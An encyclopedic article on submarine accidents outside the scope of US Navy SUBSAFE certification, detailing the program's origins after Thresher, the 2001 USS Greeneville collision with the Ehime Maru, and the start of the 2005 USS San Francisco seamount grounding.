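# Submarine accidents outside the scope of SUBSAFE certification, from USS Greeneville (2001) to USS Connecticut (2021)

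## What SUBSAFE certifies and what it leaves out

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's Submarine Safety Program, certifies that a submarine can keep water out and can return to the surface if it floods. The Navy created the program in June 1963, two months after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard, and has never lost a certified submarine.

SUBSAFE-certified submarines have still had serious accidents. In 2001 USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship, the Ehime Maru, and sank it. USS San Francisco in 2005 and USS Connecticut in 2021 ran into undersea mountains. USS Hartford in 2009 and USS Montpelier in 2012 collided with other American warships, and a shipyard fire in 2012 led to the retirement of USS Miami. These accidents began with errors of navigation, watchkeeping or command, or with a fire, rather than with a burst pipe or a cracked hull. SUBSAFE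 does not certify submarines against such errors or against fire.

### How a submarine goes down and comes up

A submarine's crew lives inside the pressure hull, a thick steel cylinder that keeps the air inside at normal pressure. The pressure of the sea outside rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth. The Navy sets a test depth for each class of submarine, which is the deepest it authorises the vessel to operate. Every pipe that brings seawater through the hull has to withstand the pressure at that depth.

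Much of a submarine's exterior lies outside the watertight hull that protects the crew. The bow dome, for example, is a light, streamlined shell over the main sonar, which the crew uses to listen for other vessels. Seawater fills the dome and presses equally on both sides of the shell, so it does not need to be very strong. An impact that smashes the dome can leave the crew without its best sonar but let no water into the compartments where people live and work.

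The main ballast tanks also lie outside the pressure hull, towards the two ends. They have openings at the bottom and vents at the top. On the surface, the vents stay shut and trapped air keeps the submarine afloat. To dive, the crew opens the vents, which lets the air escape and seawater enter from below. With its tanks full, a submarine weighs about as much as the water it displaces, so it neither rises nor sinks. The crew then steers it with movable fins called control surfaces. Horizontal fins, called planes, tilt the submarine up or down to change its depth, and the rudder turns it. Control surfaces work only when the submarine is moving. A submarine can therefore come up either by driving itself up, which requires propulsion, or by making itself lighter.

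An emergency blow is the fast way to make a submarine lighter. With the vents shut, the crew opens valves that send air from high-pressure storage bottles into the ballast tanks, and the air forces the water out through the bottom. Every cubic metre of seawater expelled gives roughly a tonne of lift. The lift grows as the submarine rises, because the outside pressure falls and the air expands, pushing out more water. Air that fills a tenth of a tank at 90 metres, where the pressure is about ten times that at the surface, fills the whole tank by the time the submarine surfaces. The submarine gathers speed on the way up, and because it weighs thousands of tonnes, there is little anyone can do to stop it once it is moving.

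The emergency blow system only expels water from the ballast tanks and cannot detect a ship overhead. The crew has to check for ships by listening on sonar and looking through the periscope before they start. If the engine room is flooding, a captain would be right to blow the tanks at once despite the small chance of hitting something. In a drill or demonstration, the valves and air bottles work the same way, but the crew has time to check first.

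### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 Thresher was making a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. It was a fast, quiet, deep-diving submarine, the first of its class. All 112 naval personnel and 17 civilians aboard died.

Nobody knows exactly what went wrong on Thresher. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gives the Navy's reconstruction, which starts with the pipes. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints, in which a melted filler metal holds two lengths of pipe together, and all were exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of the tested joints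 failed. If the sample was typical, more than 400 of the submarine's joints were substandard.

The Navy believes that one or more of them failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the propulsion it needed to drive itself to the surface. The remaining option was to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. Compressed air cools sharply as it expands, and the air in Thresher's system was damp and had to pass through constrictions, so ice formed in the piping and obstructed the airflow. By then, water was entering the engine room faster than the blow could compensate.

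A court of inquiry produced 166 findings of fact, 55 opinions and 19 recommendations. Sullivan summarized the causes as deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures. The Navy put the court's recommendations into both its operating requirements and SUBSAFE, but SUBSAFE certification applies to design, material, fabrication and testing, not to how the crew operates the submarine.

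### Two aims and a boundary

SUBSAFE's two aims closely follow the sequence of the Thresher accident, in which joints let in seawater and a frozen blow system then kept the submarine from recovering. NASA (2002), which sent a team to study the Navy's methods for use in human space flight, described the aims as "maximum reasonable assurance" that seawater stays out of the submarine and that the submarine can recover if it floods.

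To limit the work, the Navy draws a line on the submarine's plans, called the SUBSAFE boundary, around everything those two aims depend on. Each class has Boundary Books that show where the line runs. The boundary includes the pressure hull and the structure that supports it, the systems that contain or touch seawater, and the systems the crew needs to recover from flooding, including the emergency blow. Bunks, torpedo warheads and navigation charts are outside it.

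SUBSAFE can apply to a piece of equipment without covering how the crew uses it. The fitting where a periscope passes through the hull meets the programme's criterion because it has to keep the sea out. Whether the officer using the periscope notices an approaching ship has no bearing on watertightness, and SUBSAFE has no requirement about it.

NASA noted that the SUBSAFE manual does set some human-factors requirements, which are rules about fitting equipment to the people who use it. They apply to critical maintenance tasks and to operating equipment in an emergency. They cover whether a sailor can reach and turn a valve, for example, but not whether the officers should have been in those waters at that speed.

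### From pipe joint to certificate

The method is easiest to see on a small part, such as a seawater pipe joint in a new submarine's engine room.

Engineers first mark the pipe as inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and their drawings specify its metal, type of joint and required tests. The Navy writes SUBSAFE's requirements into the construction contract, and the shipyard's buyers pass them on to the pipe supplier. When the pipe arrives, an inspector checks it against its paperwork and marks it, and the yard stores it separately from ordinary stock, so that anyone can later trace the installed piece back to its batch.

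A worker then makes the joint from a written instruction and signs for it. An inspector examines it using a method that doesn't damage it, such as ultrasound, and records the reading. Later a test crew pumps water into the pipe under pressure and records whether it held. The Navy calls such records objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact about the quality of the work, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Sullivan said that without this evidence there is no basis for a certificate, however good the work was and whoever did it.

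If the joint's ultrasound reading falls outside the specification, the manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive the requirement. A separate technical authority has to weigh the risk and either refuse the departure or approve it in writing. A third group, independent of both, runs two kinds of audit. In one, auditors check the records for a planned sample of the work on a particular submarine and inspect a sample of its installed equipment, so they may never check this joint. In the other, they check whether the procedures of the organisation that did the work can be relied on to produce good joints.

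When the records are complete, the programme manager presents them to a certifying official, who must settle any dissenting opinions before approving sea trials. A second review follows the trials, and the submarine may operate without restriction only after that review.

Some years later, a mechanic may have to take the joint apart to replace a valve next to it. Because this disturbs certified work, it falls under a Navy procedure called re-entry control. Someone authorises the job, the mechanic follows a set instruction and signs, a tester repeats the tests, and an independent reviewer checks the papers before anyone closes the job. Submarines also have scheduled inspections for wear and corrosion. A submarine that misses one can lose permission to submerge unless the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the Navy's shipbuilding and engineering organisation, grants a waiver.

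These certification records can still be wrong. In *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*, Schaffer (2015), who was deputy director of the programme's safety and quality office, described several failures. In one, a 1987 military specification relied on a commercial standard for pipe and added some tests to it. When the commercial standard later dropped tests or made them optional, both the distributors and the Navy's own inspectors wrongly concluded that those tests could stop. Pipe that had missed required tests went into critical places on submarines. In another, the owner of a distributor called Bristol Alloys went to jail after the company altered genuine records to cover metal of other sizes. The fraud came to light when somebody compared the distributor's record for one part with the original mill's and found that they did not match.

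Nobody lied in a subtler case involving a nickel-copper-aluminium alloy. The supplier changed its melting process, which left more of the metal at one end of each ingot short of aluminium, the source of most of the alloy's strength. Nobody told the operator who trimmed the ingots to cut off more. The laboratory took its samples too far from the trimmed end to detect the remaining weak metal, so its results were accurate for the samples but misleading about the bar as a whole.

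These failures occurred inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and they are the reason for the word "reasonable" in "maximum reasonable assurance". The records allowed the Navy to judge each installation of the doubtful pipe separately afterward, and the shipbuilder to inspect the metal from Bristol Alloys and replace or accept it case by case.

### Hazards that belong to other programmes

In February 2019 Sullivan, by then a retired vice admiral, gave Navy engineers a lecture on submarine safety. McKnight (2019), in *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*, quoted his summary of what the programme covers: "It doesn't cover electrical hazards or shipboard fires. Flooding and flooding recovery; that's it." In 2003 Sullivan had presented this narrow scope to Congress as deliberate, because it kept the programme focused on its purpose. He treated even the success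 of the submarine's mission as a side benefit outside that purpose.

Other bodies oversee most of the remaining engineering hazards. The table draws on NASA's survey and on NAVSEA's *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019), a chapter of the manual for officials who supervise shipbuilders.

| Hazard | Who deals with it | What the work covers |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding and recovery from it | SUBSAFE | Pressure hull, seawater systems, recovery systems |
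| Reactor accidents | Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy | Design, construction, operation and crew training |
| Accidents with weapons | Weapons System Explosives Safety Review Board | Accidental detonation and handling |
| Danger to divers and to crews of small submersibles | Deep Submergence Systems programme | Equipment, and the procedures for maintaining and operating it |
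| Faults in computerised steering and diving | Fly-By-Wire Ship Control System programme | Software, and the electronics that run it |
| Electric shock, battery explosions, steam and similar hazards | Managers of each new submarine design, under a general military safety standard | Analysis of hazards during design |

Two of these related programmes address human conduct more than SUBSAFE does. Naval Reactors gives its operators more than a year of academic and practical training before they qualify. The Deep Submergence programme, which dates from 1964, aims to prevent procedural failures as well as material ones.

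SUBSAFE does not certify protection from fire, but engineers studied the 1988 fire aboard USS Bonefish as part of the programme's culture, when the Navy's annual safety training reviewed it along with the loss of Thresher. NASA's chart of submarine hazards groups fire with toxic materials and workplace safety, and NASA's team did not investigate it.

The chart has no entry for collision or running aground. It shows who within NAVSEA is responsible for each hazard, and NAVSEA designs, buys and maintains submarines. The fleet operates them, so it is responsible for making sure that the navigator knows where the submarine is and that the officer on watch understands what sonar is picking up.

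### How the boundary has moved

The Navy has revised the SUBSAFE boundary many times. It made 37 changes to the original criterion of December 1963 before turning it into a manual in 1974. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had since redefined the boundary because submarines had become better at recovering from flooding and because the Navy had established a disciplined way of identifying and controlling materials. The first reason makes sense in light of Thresher. The danger of a leak depends on how much water the ballast tanks can expel in the same time, so a better blow system changes which pipes could sink the submarine.

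The stated purpose has also widened slightly beyond Sullivan's "that's it". The programme NAVSEA described in 2019 covers recovery from control surface casualties as well as from flooding. The typical case is a stern plane that jams in the dive position and drives the submarine down. No water has entered, but as in flooding, the submarine is heading for a depth at which its hull will fail, and the crew needs much of the same equipment to recover.

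In 2004 the Navy issued a separate manual and set up a separate certification for fly-by-wire submarines, to supplement SUBSAFE. In these submarines the helmsman's controls send signals to a computer, which moves the planes and rudder. The Seawolf class has a limited version that can fall back on ordinary hydraulics, and the later Virginia class relies on fly-by-wire for most of its ship control. A software fault could put a submarine into a dive or stop it from recovering, which are dangers SUBSAFE is meant to address, but SUBSAFE relies on evidence such as weld records and pressure tests, which don't apply to software. The Navy's early work on the problem had produced ten rules, the main one being that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

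### What follows from a certificate

The shipbuilder Electric Boat described its own certification to its workforce as a written guarantee that the submarine's material condition matches the authorised design and meets every requirement. The guarantee is strong, but it covers only material condition. More generally, a certificate for property P under conditions C gives no assurance about a different property Q, or about P outside C. A certificate's certified scope is the set of components, properties and conditions it covers.

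SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's watertight integrity and its ability to recover from flooding or a jammed control surface. The conditions for this certification include staying within test depth, keeping up scheduled inspections and doing all work inside the SUBSAFE boundary under re-entry control. SUBSAFE does not certify the accuracy of charts, the alertness of sonar operators or the speed at which fire can spread through a compartment. The hull's watertight integrity is still within SUBSAFE's subject matter when a submarine goes below its test depth, but the submarine no longer meets the conditions for certification. Much the same is true of a submarine halfway through an overhaul, with its systems open and its paperwork unfinished, which needs a fresh round of certification before it returns to sea.

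Something that SUBSAFE does not certify may still be in good order. Many submarines, for example, have been navigated well without any SUBSAFE assurance about their navigation. What SUBSAFE does certify also still matters when something outside its scope fails. A crew that has steered into an undersea mountain is much better off in a sound hull than in a leaky one, even though SUBSAFE's two aims do not cover how hard an impact the hull can take.

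A Navy this careful about pipe joints may also be careful about everything else, but weld records can't establish that. Supporting the conclusion would require examining how crews stand watch, plan a route and look for ships before surfacing.

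## USS Greeneville and the sinking of the Ehime Maru, 2001

At 13:43 on 9 February 2001, nine nautical miles south of Oahu, Hawaii, the nuclear-powered attack submarine USS Greeneville surfaced underneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fisheries training ship for high-school students. The Ehime Maru sank within minutes. Nine of the 35 people aboard died, including four students. No one on the submarine was hurt.

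Greeneville's captain, Commander Scott Waddle, had ordered an emergency blow as a demonstration for civilian visitors. The maneuver, a fast ascent using compressed air, is intended to save a flooding submarine.

A recorder on the submarine stored its course, speed, depth and sonar data, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with where the two vessels actually were. *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision* (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) sets out what three American admirals learned from 12 days of testimony and evidence. (This is Rear Admiral Paul F. Sullivan, not the Paul E. Sullivan who testified to Congress about SUBSAFE.) The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency that investigates transport accidents, ran its own inquiry and published its *Marine Accident Brief* (2005). The two reports agree closely on the sequence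 of events.

### A cruise for sixteen visitors

The Navy takes civilians to sea to build public support, and in 2000 its Pacific submarine force ran about 50 such cruises. Greeneville's visitors were originally going to join the first day of a longer training voyage. The submarine's command asked to spend that weekend in port, so its squadron postponed the voyage to 12 February but kept the visitors' date. Greeneville therefore went to sea on 9 February solely for its 16 guests, which Navy instructions did not allow.

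About a quarter of the crew stayed ashore, including six sonar operators and their chief, who were at a training centre. According to Nathman and colleagues, the chief was fairly new to the submarine and had already concluded that his team needed to work on estimating the distance and movement of other ships. On board, sailors swapped duties without approval, so people not on the signed list filled 9 of 13 watch positions in the forward part of the submarine. One of the three men in the sonar room had not yet qualified, and nobody was assigned to supervise him.

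The sonar repeater was also broken. This screen near the periscopes normally showed the officer running the control room what the sonar operators next door could see. The navigator found the fault before the submarine left the pier, but Navy rules allowed the submarine to sail without the repeater. By contrast, a submarine that misses a SUBSAFE inspection can lose permission to submerge.

In place of the screen, officers could walk into the sonar room and look. Waddle expected them to do that more often than usual but did not order them to. The officer of the deck, who directs the submarine's movements on the captain's behalf, visited the sonar room before taking over at 11:43 but did not return before the collision.

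By then Greeneville was starting to fall behind schedule. The officers' dining room seated only ten, so the visitors ate in two sittings, and a display of steep climbs and dives planned for 12:30 began at about 13:15. The submarine had to be at a meeting point outside Pearl Harbor at 14:00, but at around 13:00 the navigator worked out that it still had 12 or 13 miles to go. The executive officer, who is second in command, told Waddle, who was signing photographs for the guests. Waddle answered that they would probably be late.

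### Finding a ship's distance by listening

A submerged submarine finds other ships mainly by listening with passive sonar. This gives the direction of a sound, called its bearing, in degrees clockwise from north, but not its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which can give a distance. But it misses some ships, detects others that aren't there, and fills the water with noise that interferes with passive sonar. Crews therefore prefer to estimate a contact's range, course and speed from the way its bearing changes over time, a method called target motion analysis.

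The principle is familiar from watching traffic. An onlooker has to turn his head quickly to follow a car crossing the road in front of him, while a car on the horizon going just as fast hardly seems to move. What matters is the crossing speed, meaning how fast the two vessels are moving relative to each other at right angles to the line between them:

bearing change in degrees per minute ≈ 0.955 × crossing speed in knots ÷ range in nautical miles

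The factor of 0.955 only converts knots and nautical miles into degrees per minute. At a crossing speed of 5 knots, a ship's bearing changes by about 0.24 degrees a minute at 20 nautical miles and about 2.4 degrees a minute at 2 nautical miles.

Sonar measures only the left-hand side of this formula. A rate of 0.24 degrees a minute fits both a crossing speed of 5 knots at 20 miles and one of half a knot at 2 miles. In the second case, the ship might be heading almost straight at the submarine. As long as both vessels hold their course and speed, more bearings will not distinguish the two cases.

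The submarine can separate them by turning. Suppose the turn changes the crossing speed by 8 knots, which the crew can calculate from their own movements. The contact's bearing rate then changes by about 3.8 degrees a minute if it is 2 miles away, which is easy to notice, but by only about 0.4 if it is 20 miles away. The method assumes that the other ship holds its course and speed, and it takes time. Greeneville's crew needed two straight runs, called legs, of about three minutes each, at a steady depth and about 10 knots.

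When the bearing between two vessels stays constant, all of their relative motion is along the line between them. If the range is also shrinking, they are on a collision course. A harmless ship far away also has a nearly steady bearing, and the two cases can look much the same on a sonar screen, so the usual precaution is to assume that the ship is getting closer. Greeneville's fire control technician, whose job was to estimate range, course and speed from sonar bearings, knew this rule. He told the NTSB that with a low or steady bearing rate, "you assume that he's closing."

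### A contact to the north

Greeneville's sonar first picked up the Ehime Maru at about 12:32, almost due north and about 20 nautical miles away. Greeneville was heading north, and the Ehime Maru, once its crew had stowed the anchor, was heading slightly east of south at 11 knots on autopilot. The vessels were approaching nearly head-on, which produces very little change in bearing.

The technician first entered estimates that showed the ship approaching. At about 12:58 he changed its course from closing to opening, or moving away. The NTSB found that he had no analysis to support the change. He had assumed that the contacts were the usual local trawlers and pleasure craft. The sonar supervisor also assumed that the ship was far off, near the island, and probably going away, because its bearing had barely moved in 40 minutes.

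Either a distant ship or an approaching one would have produced those bearings, and Greeneville had done little that could distinguish between the two. Apart from one turn at 12:40, it had sailed straight south and then straight north. That turn was meant to let sonar listen to the area behind the submarine, where the submarine's own noise drowns out other sounds. Instead, it put the Ehime Maru in that area, and sonar lost the ship for about 13 minutes.

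The delay was not in itself a serious mistake, because a submarine at 650 feet passes well under a fishing vessel. The NTSB accepted that the crew could leave careful analysis until shortly before they came up, but they then had to do it properly, with the estimate already in the computer becoming increasingly wrong.

The table compares the computer's range estimates with the actual ranges. The estimates and the first five actual ranges are from Nathman and colleagues, and the last two are from the NTSB. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards.

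| Time | Estimated range (yards) | Actual range (yards) | Estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:14 | 15,000 | about 15,000 | Moving away |
| 13:25 | 14,000 | about 10,000 | Moving away |
| 13:31 | 14,000 | about 6,000 | Moving away |
| 13:33 | 15,000 | about 5,000 | Moving away |
| 13:37 | 16,000 | about 3,000 | Moving away |
| 13:37:48 | 4,000 | 2,510 | Approaching |
| 13:40 | 3,000 | about 2,240 | Approaching |

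At 13:14 the computer's estimate of the Ehime Maru's distance was about right, but its estimate of the ship's direction was wrong. The technician barely changed these estimates over the next 23 minutes, while the ship came closer by several hundred yards a minute.

### Ninety seconds on a useful course

From 13:15 to 13:31 Waddle showed the visitors steep changes of depth and then hard turns at high speed. He gave the orders himself, and the officer of the deck repeated them to the men at the controls. Hard turns smear the traces on a sonar display, and the sonar supervisor compared the result to spaghetti. One sonar operator later said he had reported during these manoeuvres that the signal from the Ehime Maru was getting stronger, which can mean that a ship is getting closer, but the supervisor did not remember hearing the report.

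The emergency blow was next on the programme. The crew would first go up to periscope depth, about 60 feet, to look for ships, then dive again before blowing the tanks. Waddle told the officer of the deck to be at periscope depth within five minutes. He later testified that following his own standing orders would have taken at least eight. He said he had wanted to give the officer, whom he considered slow and methodical, a goal. The officer normally held a briefing before going up, where the crew at sonar, fire control and the other stations compared what they knew, but he skipped it given the time limit.

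By this time Greeneville had settled on a course of 340 degrees, slightly west of north, which was a good course for locating the Ehime Maru. Seen along the line between them, the submarine was now moving left and the ship was moving right, so their crossing speeds added together. The sonar's raw data showed the bearing shifting by 6 degrees a minute. At the computer's range of 15,000 yards, that rate would require a crossing speed of about 46 knots, but the combined speed of the two vessels was less than 30, so the ship had to be much closer than the crew thought.

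Nobody saw it, because the displays had not recovered from the turns and the submarine stayed on this course for only about 90 seconds. It was slowing and rising for most of that time, and held a roughly steady speed and depth for about 20 seconds. Waddle looked in on sonar, thought both known contacts were still far to the north, and ordered a turn to 120 degrees to check the area behind the submarine.

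On the new course, both vessels were moving to the right across the line between them, so their crossing motions largely cancelled and the bearing became steady again. The crew took this as a further sign that the ship was distant. Nathman and colleagues found that the turn had put Greeneville on a collision course and that the crew never knew it. The NTSB calculated that if Waddle had held each course for the required three minutes, the sonar would have shown a total bearing change of about 50 degrees instead of about 10.

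The turn also revealed a new contact, and the technician gave it most of his attention because he knew little about it. Waddle and the officer of the deck missed or misunderstood the report of the new ship and believed there were still only two contacts. Waddle then announced that he had a good feel for the contact picture, which the technician assumed included the new contact. The executive officer, standing in the sonar room, was surprised to hear the order to go up because he had expected another leg. He assumed the others had enough information.

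At 13:37:48, with the submarine already rising, the technician updated his estimate of the Ehime Maru's position to 4,000 yards away and approaching, which was roughly correct. The computer had used the bearings from the short run on 340 degrees that no person had been able to read. Waddle's standing orders required the technician to report any contact at 4,000 yards or less, but he didn't. He told investigators that he was rushing to get everything ready and hadn't noticed that the range had dropped by more than 10,000 yards.

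### Sixty-six seconds at periscope depth

A periscope search is partly a check on sonar. It can reveal a sailing boat or drifting ship too quiet to hear, or a mistake in the target motion analysis. The Navy's procedure takes more than three minutes. The operator makes three quick sweeps for anything dangerously close, searches the sky, and then slowly scans the horizon at high magnification.

Greeneville spent 66 seconds at periscope depth. The officer of the deck made the three quick sweeps, reported no close contacts and began searching the sky. Waddle then took the periscope and had the submarine rise another two feet to see over the waves. He looked in the directions where he remembered the contacts being, without asking the technician, who could have given him the exact bearings.

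The Ehime Maru was a little over a nautical mile away. It was white against white haze and turned partly towards the periscope, so only about half its length showed. Waves had been washing over the lens. That morning the navigator had watched two trawlers at about 8,000 yards. After looking away, he could easily find the dark one again but had difficulty finding the white one. He did not tell the officer who relieved him, or Waddle.

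Meanwhile, two men were listening for ships' radar signals. They heard several, but none was strong enough to count as close. The Ehime Maru's radar was on, and Nathman and colleagues concluded that its signal would have reached the warning level if the submarine had stayed at periscope depth longer.

The failed periscope search also led the technician to dismiss evidence that the ship was close. At about 13:40 he finally noticed that his computer showed the Ehime Maru at close range, by then 3,000 yards. Because he had just heard two officers report that they could see nothing, and had seen nothing himself on the periscope's video screen, he decided that the computer was wrong and moved the ship out to 9,000 yards. According to the recorded data, this change came about half a minute after the collision, with the ship's speed listed as an impossible 99 knots.

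Waddle's search was a poor test of the sonar picture because he began it believing that no ship was near, which affected where and how long he looked. The technician then treated the result as independent evidence. A longer search, or one along the bearings in the computer, would have been more likely to reveal the error.

### The blow and the rudder

Waddle ordered a fast dive to 400 feet and a left turn towards the harbour. When Greeneville reached that depth, the Ehime Maru was less than 1,000 yards away, and the turn was bringing the submarine's bow round towards it.

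At 13:42:25 a visitor, supervised by a crewman, operated the levers that sent air at 4,500 pounds per square inch into the ballast tanks for 10 seconds. After that, nobody could have prevented the submarine from surfacing. It struck the Ehime Maru 50 seconds later.

Greeneville's hull hit the Ehime Maru first, just behind the sail, the tower on top of the submarine. The upper rudder, which stands upright at the stern like a fin, hit next. The Navy had strengthened both the sail and the rudder so that the submarine could surface through Arctic ice. As Greeneville drove on, the rudder sliced through the bottom of the ship from right to left. Divers found a cut two to three feet wide. The rudder also left a hole about its own shape and size in the wall between the engine control room and the engine room. It came out through the ship's left side, leaving a gash that reached 11.5 feet above the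 keel.

The Ehime Maru had a double bottom and watertight walls, which can keep a ship afloat after moderate damage. The submarine's rudder went through both layers of the bottom and opened several compartments at once, including the engine room and a stairwell that let water rise straight to the decks above. All power failed within about five seconds. One engineering crewman, who had been on the lowest deck with two engineers he never saw again, thought the inrushing water had carried him up through an opening to the deck above.

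Investigators found dents in the rudder, one puncture in its metal skin and large areas stripped of their covering tiles. The sail was undamaged. It is hard to say how much the rudder's strengthening for ice mattered, because a submarine of more than 6,000 tons rising under a ship this size would probably have done severe damage with an ordinary rudder too. The NTSB thought the damage to the ship was so unusual that it would be impractical to design ships of this size to survive it.

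### The people outside the hull

Greeneville's emergency blow system, which SUBSAFE certifies, worked as designed. Air emptied the ballast tanks, and the submarine rose from 400 feet in under a minute, striking the Ehime Maru and killing people on board. The system's speed helps a crew survive flooding but also endangers anyone overhead.

Nathman and colleagues recorded that the crew found no flooding. One of the seals where the propeller shaft passes through the hull had failed, but a second seal kept the water out. Greeneville returned to Pearl Harbor under its own power the next morning.

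| | Greeneville | Ehime Maru |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | 123 | 35 |
| Deaths | 0 | 9 |
| Injuries | 0 | 10, one of them serious |
| Damage | $1.44 million | $8.8 million, a total loss |

The Navy spent another $60 million recovering the Ehime Maru. Contractors lifted it from 2,000 feet of water so that divers could search it in the shallows, where they found eight of the nine bodies.

SUBSAFE's two aims concern the people inside the submarine, and it has no requirement about people on other vessels. Those aboard the Ehime Maru had few ways to protect themselves. Navy rules make the submerged submarine wholly responsible for avoiding a collision, because the crew of a surface ship usually don't know it is there. The Ehime Maru's captain had his radar on and saw no other ship nearby, and he did nothing to cause the accident.

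Greeneville could do little for the survivors. An emergency blow leaves a submarine low in the water, and waves were washing over the deck hatches. When the crew tried to approach a life raft, the submarine pushed waves into it and frightened the people inside. The crew decided it was safer to wait for the Coast Guard, whose first helicopter arrived at 14:27. Coast Guard boats picked up all 26 survivors.

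Nothing in either inquiry suggests that SUBSAFE made Waddle careless about other ships. He did testify that he was confident the blow system would work as designed, and it worked.

### What part the visitors played

After the accident, much of the public attention went to the civilians who had been at the controls. One sat at the helm, one worked the levers for the blow and one sounded the alarm. The evidence that they caused the collision is weak. Nathman and colleagues found that the visitors at the helm and the levers were closely and constantly supervised. Drawing partly on testimony from Rear Admiral Charles Griffiths, who had led the Navy's preliminary investigation, they also found that surfacing was unavoidable once the blow had begun. The submarine would therefore have come up in the same place if a trained sailor had pulled the levers on that order.

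There is a stronger case that the visitors who were only watching interfered with the crew's work. When the demonstrations began, 33 people were in the control and sonar rooms. Some visitors stood between the technician and the large paper chart on which he had to plot contacts, and he stopped updating it. Others blocked the officer of the deck's view of the computer screens. In the sonar room, operators tried to answer questions while they worked, until an off-duty colleague who had come in to fetch his jacket asked the guests to leave.

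The technician told the Navy's court that the guests had not interfered with his duties, but he cited them as one reason for abandoning the chart, along with the difficulty of plotting during fast manoeuvres and the small number of ships nearby. He also told the NTSB that he had never kept the chart up on any visitor cruise when civilians were in the control room. He may have honestly felt that the guests did not interfere because he was used to working without the chart when visitors were present.

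The NTSB concluded that the visitors did not directly cause the accident, but that the crew's failure to manage them, and Waddle's in particular, contributed to it. It was more concerned that Waddle was busy hosting and that his sailors were reluctant to interrupt him than that the chart was out of date. An up-to-date chart would have made no difference, because neither Waddle nor the officer of the deck had tried to consult it. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included Waddle's decision to order the blow and poor communication among the senior members of the watch.

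The guests may also have been the reason for the hurry. Waddle testified that he had accepted being late and was not rushing, but according to the NTSB, he said in his 2003 autobiography that he had hurried because the visitors had to be back for an appointment. The autobiography is more convincing because it fits the five-minute order and the short periscope search.

The visitors' presence only partly explains why no one spoke up. Waddle's crew admired him and were used to his taking charge. In January the navigator had told him that he was depriving his officers of practice by directing so much himself. Waddle replied that they would learn by watching him do it correctly. The most senior guest was a Navy captain, the chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force. He thought events were moving too fast but decided to wait until they were back in port to say so.

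### Discipline and changes

Waddle faced a disciplinary hearing instead of a court-martial. An admiral found him guilty of dereliction of duty and of negligently hazarding a vessel. The Navy removed him from command and allowed him to retire that October. The officer of the deck received counselling, and the technician had his own disciplinary hearing. The Navy also admonished the executive officer, the senior enlisted man and the sonar supervisor. The technician and the supervisor had to requalify before standing those watches again.

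Investigators also asked why the Navy had not noticed weaknesses in the crew earlier. Greeneville had left the normal cycle of deployments in 1998, when the Navy chose it to test a small submersible for special forces. Its squadron used to examine each crew's tactical skills every 12 to 15 months, but in 1999 the Navy tied the examination to preparation for deployment, so a submarine that was not deploying could go without one. Greeneville had not had a formal examination since 1998. The squadron had also lost staff and was preoccupied with another submarine.

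A senior staff officer told the NTSB that the signs visible to the squadron, such as a clean submarine and a happy crew, had all looked good, but that a detailed study of the crew's basic practices would have revealed trouble coming. He may be right, but Nathman and colleagues reported that a training team had assessed the sonar division aboard the submarine only weeks before the collision. The team rated the division average, with the potential to become the best on the Pearl Harbor waterfront. An inspection may not show how a crew will behave when the captain is in a hurry and visitors are in the control room.

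After the collision, the Navy began examining every submarine regularly, whether or not it was about to deploy. A crew now had to pass three major tactical tests in 15 months and two engineering inspections. The Navy also made the collision a case study in its training for submarine officers.

The visitor cruises continued, with the court's support. In August 2003, new rules for the Pacific submarine force required submarines to submit planned demonstrations to the force commander, who had to consider how many other ships were likely to be in the area. Each group of four to eight visitors needed an escort with no other duties. Visitors could no longer operate equipment without the commander's advance approval. The rules also recommended taking visitors to the crew's dining area to watch a film or the periscope view while the submarine prepared to come up.

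Greeneville had two more accidents within a year of the collision, both after Waddle had lost his command. In August 2001 it ran aground while entering port at Saipan, in the western Pacific. In January 2002 it collided with USS Ogden, an American amphibious transport ship, off the coast of Oman.

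## USS San Francisco strikes a seamount, 2005

An undersea mountain, unlike the ship that Greeneville hit, makes no noise for a submarine to detect. Active sonar would reveal one ahead, but submarines rarely use it because its pulses also give away their position. To stay clear of the seabed, crews rely mostly on charts and on regular measurements of the depth beneath them.

On 8 January 2005, USS San Francisco, an attack submarine travelling from its base on Guam to Brisbane, Australia, ran into a seamount, or undersea mountain, about 360 miles southeast of Guam. It was 525 feet down and moving at its maximum speed of about 33 knots (38 mph). One sailor died, and 97 of the other people aboard reported injuries. The seamount was missing from the chart the crew was using, but other charts on the submarine marked a hazard about three miles from it.

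The Navy's command investigation produced a 124-page report, which the Pacific Fleet released in May 2005 with many passages blacked out. McMichael (2005) described it in detail in *Official report*, written for the newspaper Navy Times. For *Adrift 500 Feet Under The Sea, A Minute Was An Eternity*, Drew (2005) also interviewed Commander Kevin Mooney, who captained the submarine, and 15 of his crew.

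### How a submarine plans a voyage

On 4 January, the Seventh Fleet's submarine operating authority in Japan issued San Francisco's routing instructions, known as a subnote. According to *Navy Faults navigational procedures In crash Of Sub* (Hamilton, 2005), a subnote gives the submarine a track, an average speed and several points to reach at set times. It also assigns a moving haven, an area that travels along the track with the submarine and that the Navy keeps clear of its other submarines and of towed sonar equipment. San Francisco's haven was 40 miles wide.

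A moving haven protects a submarine from other vessels, but does not mean anyone has checked the area for seamounts. San Francisco's subnote listed no navigation hazards.

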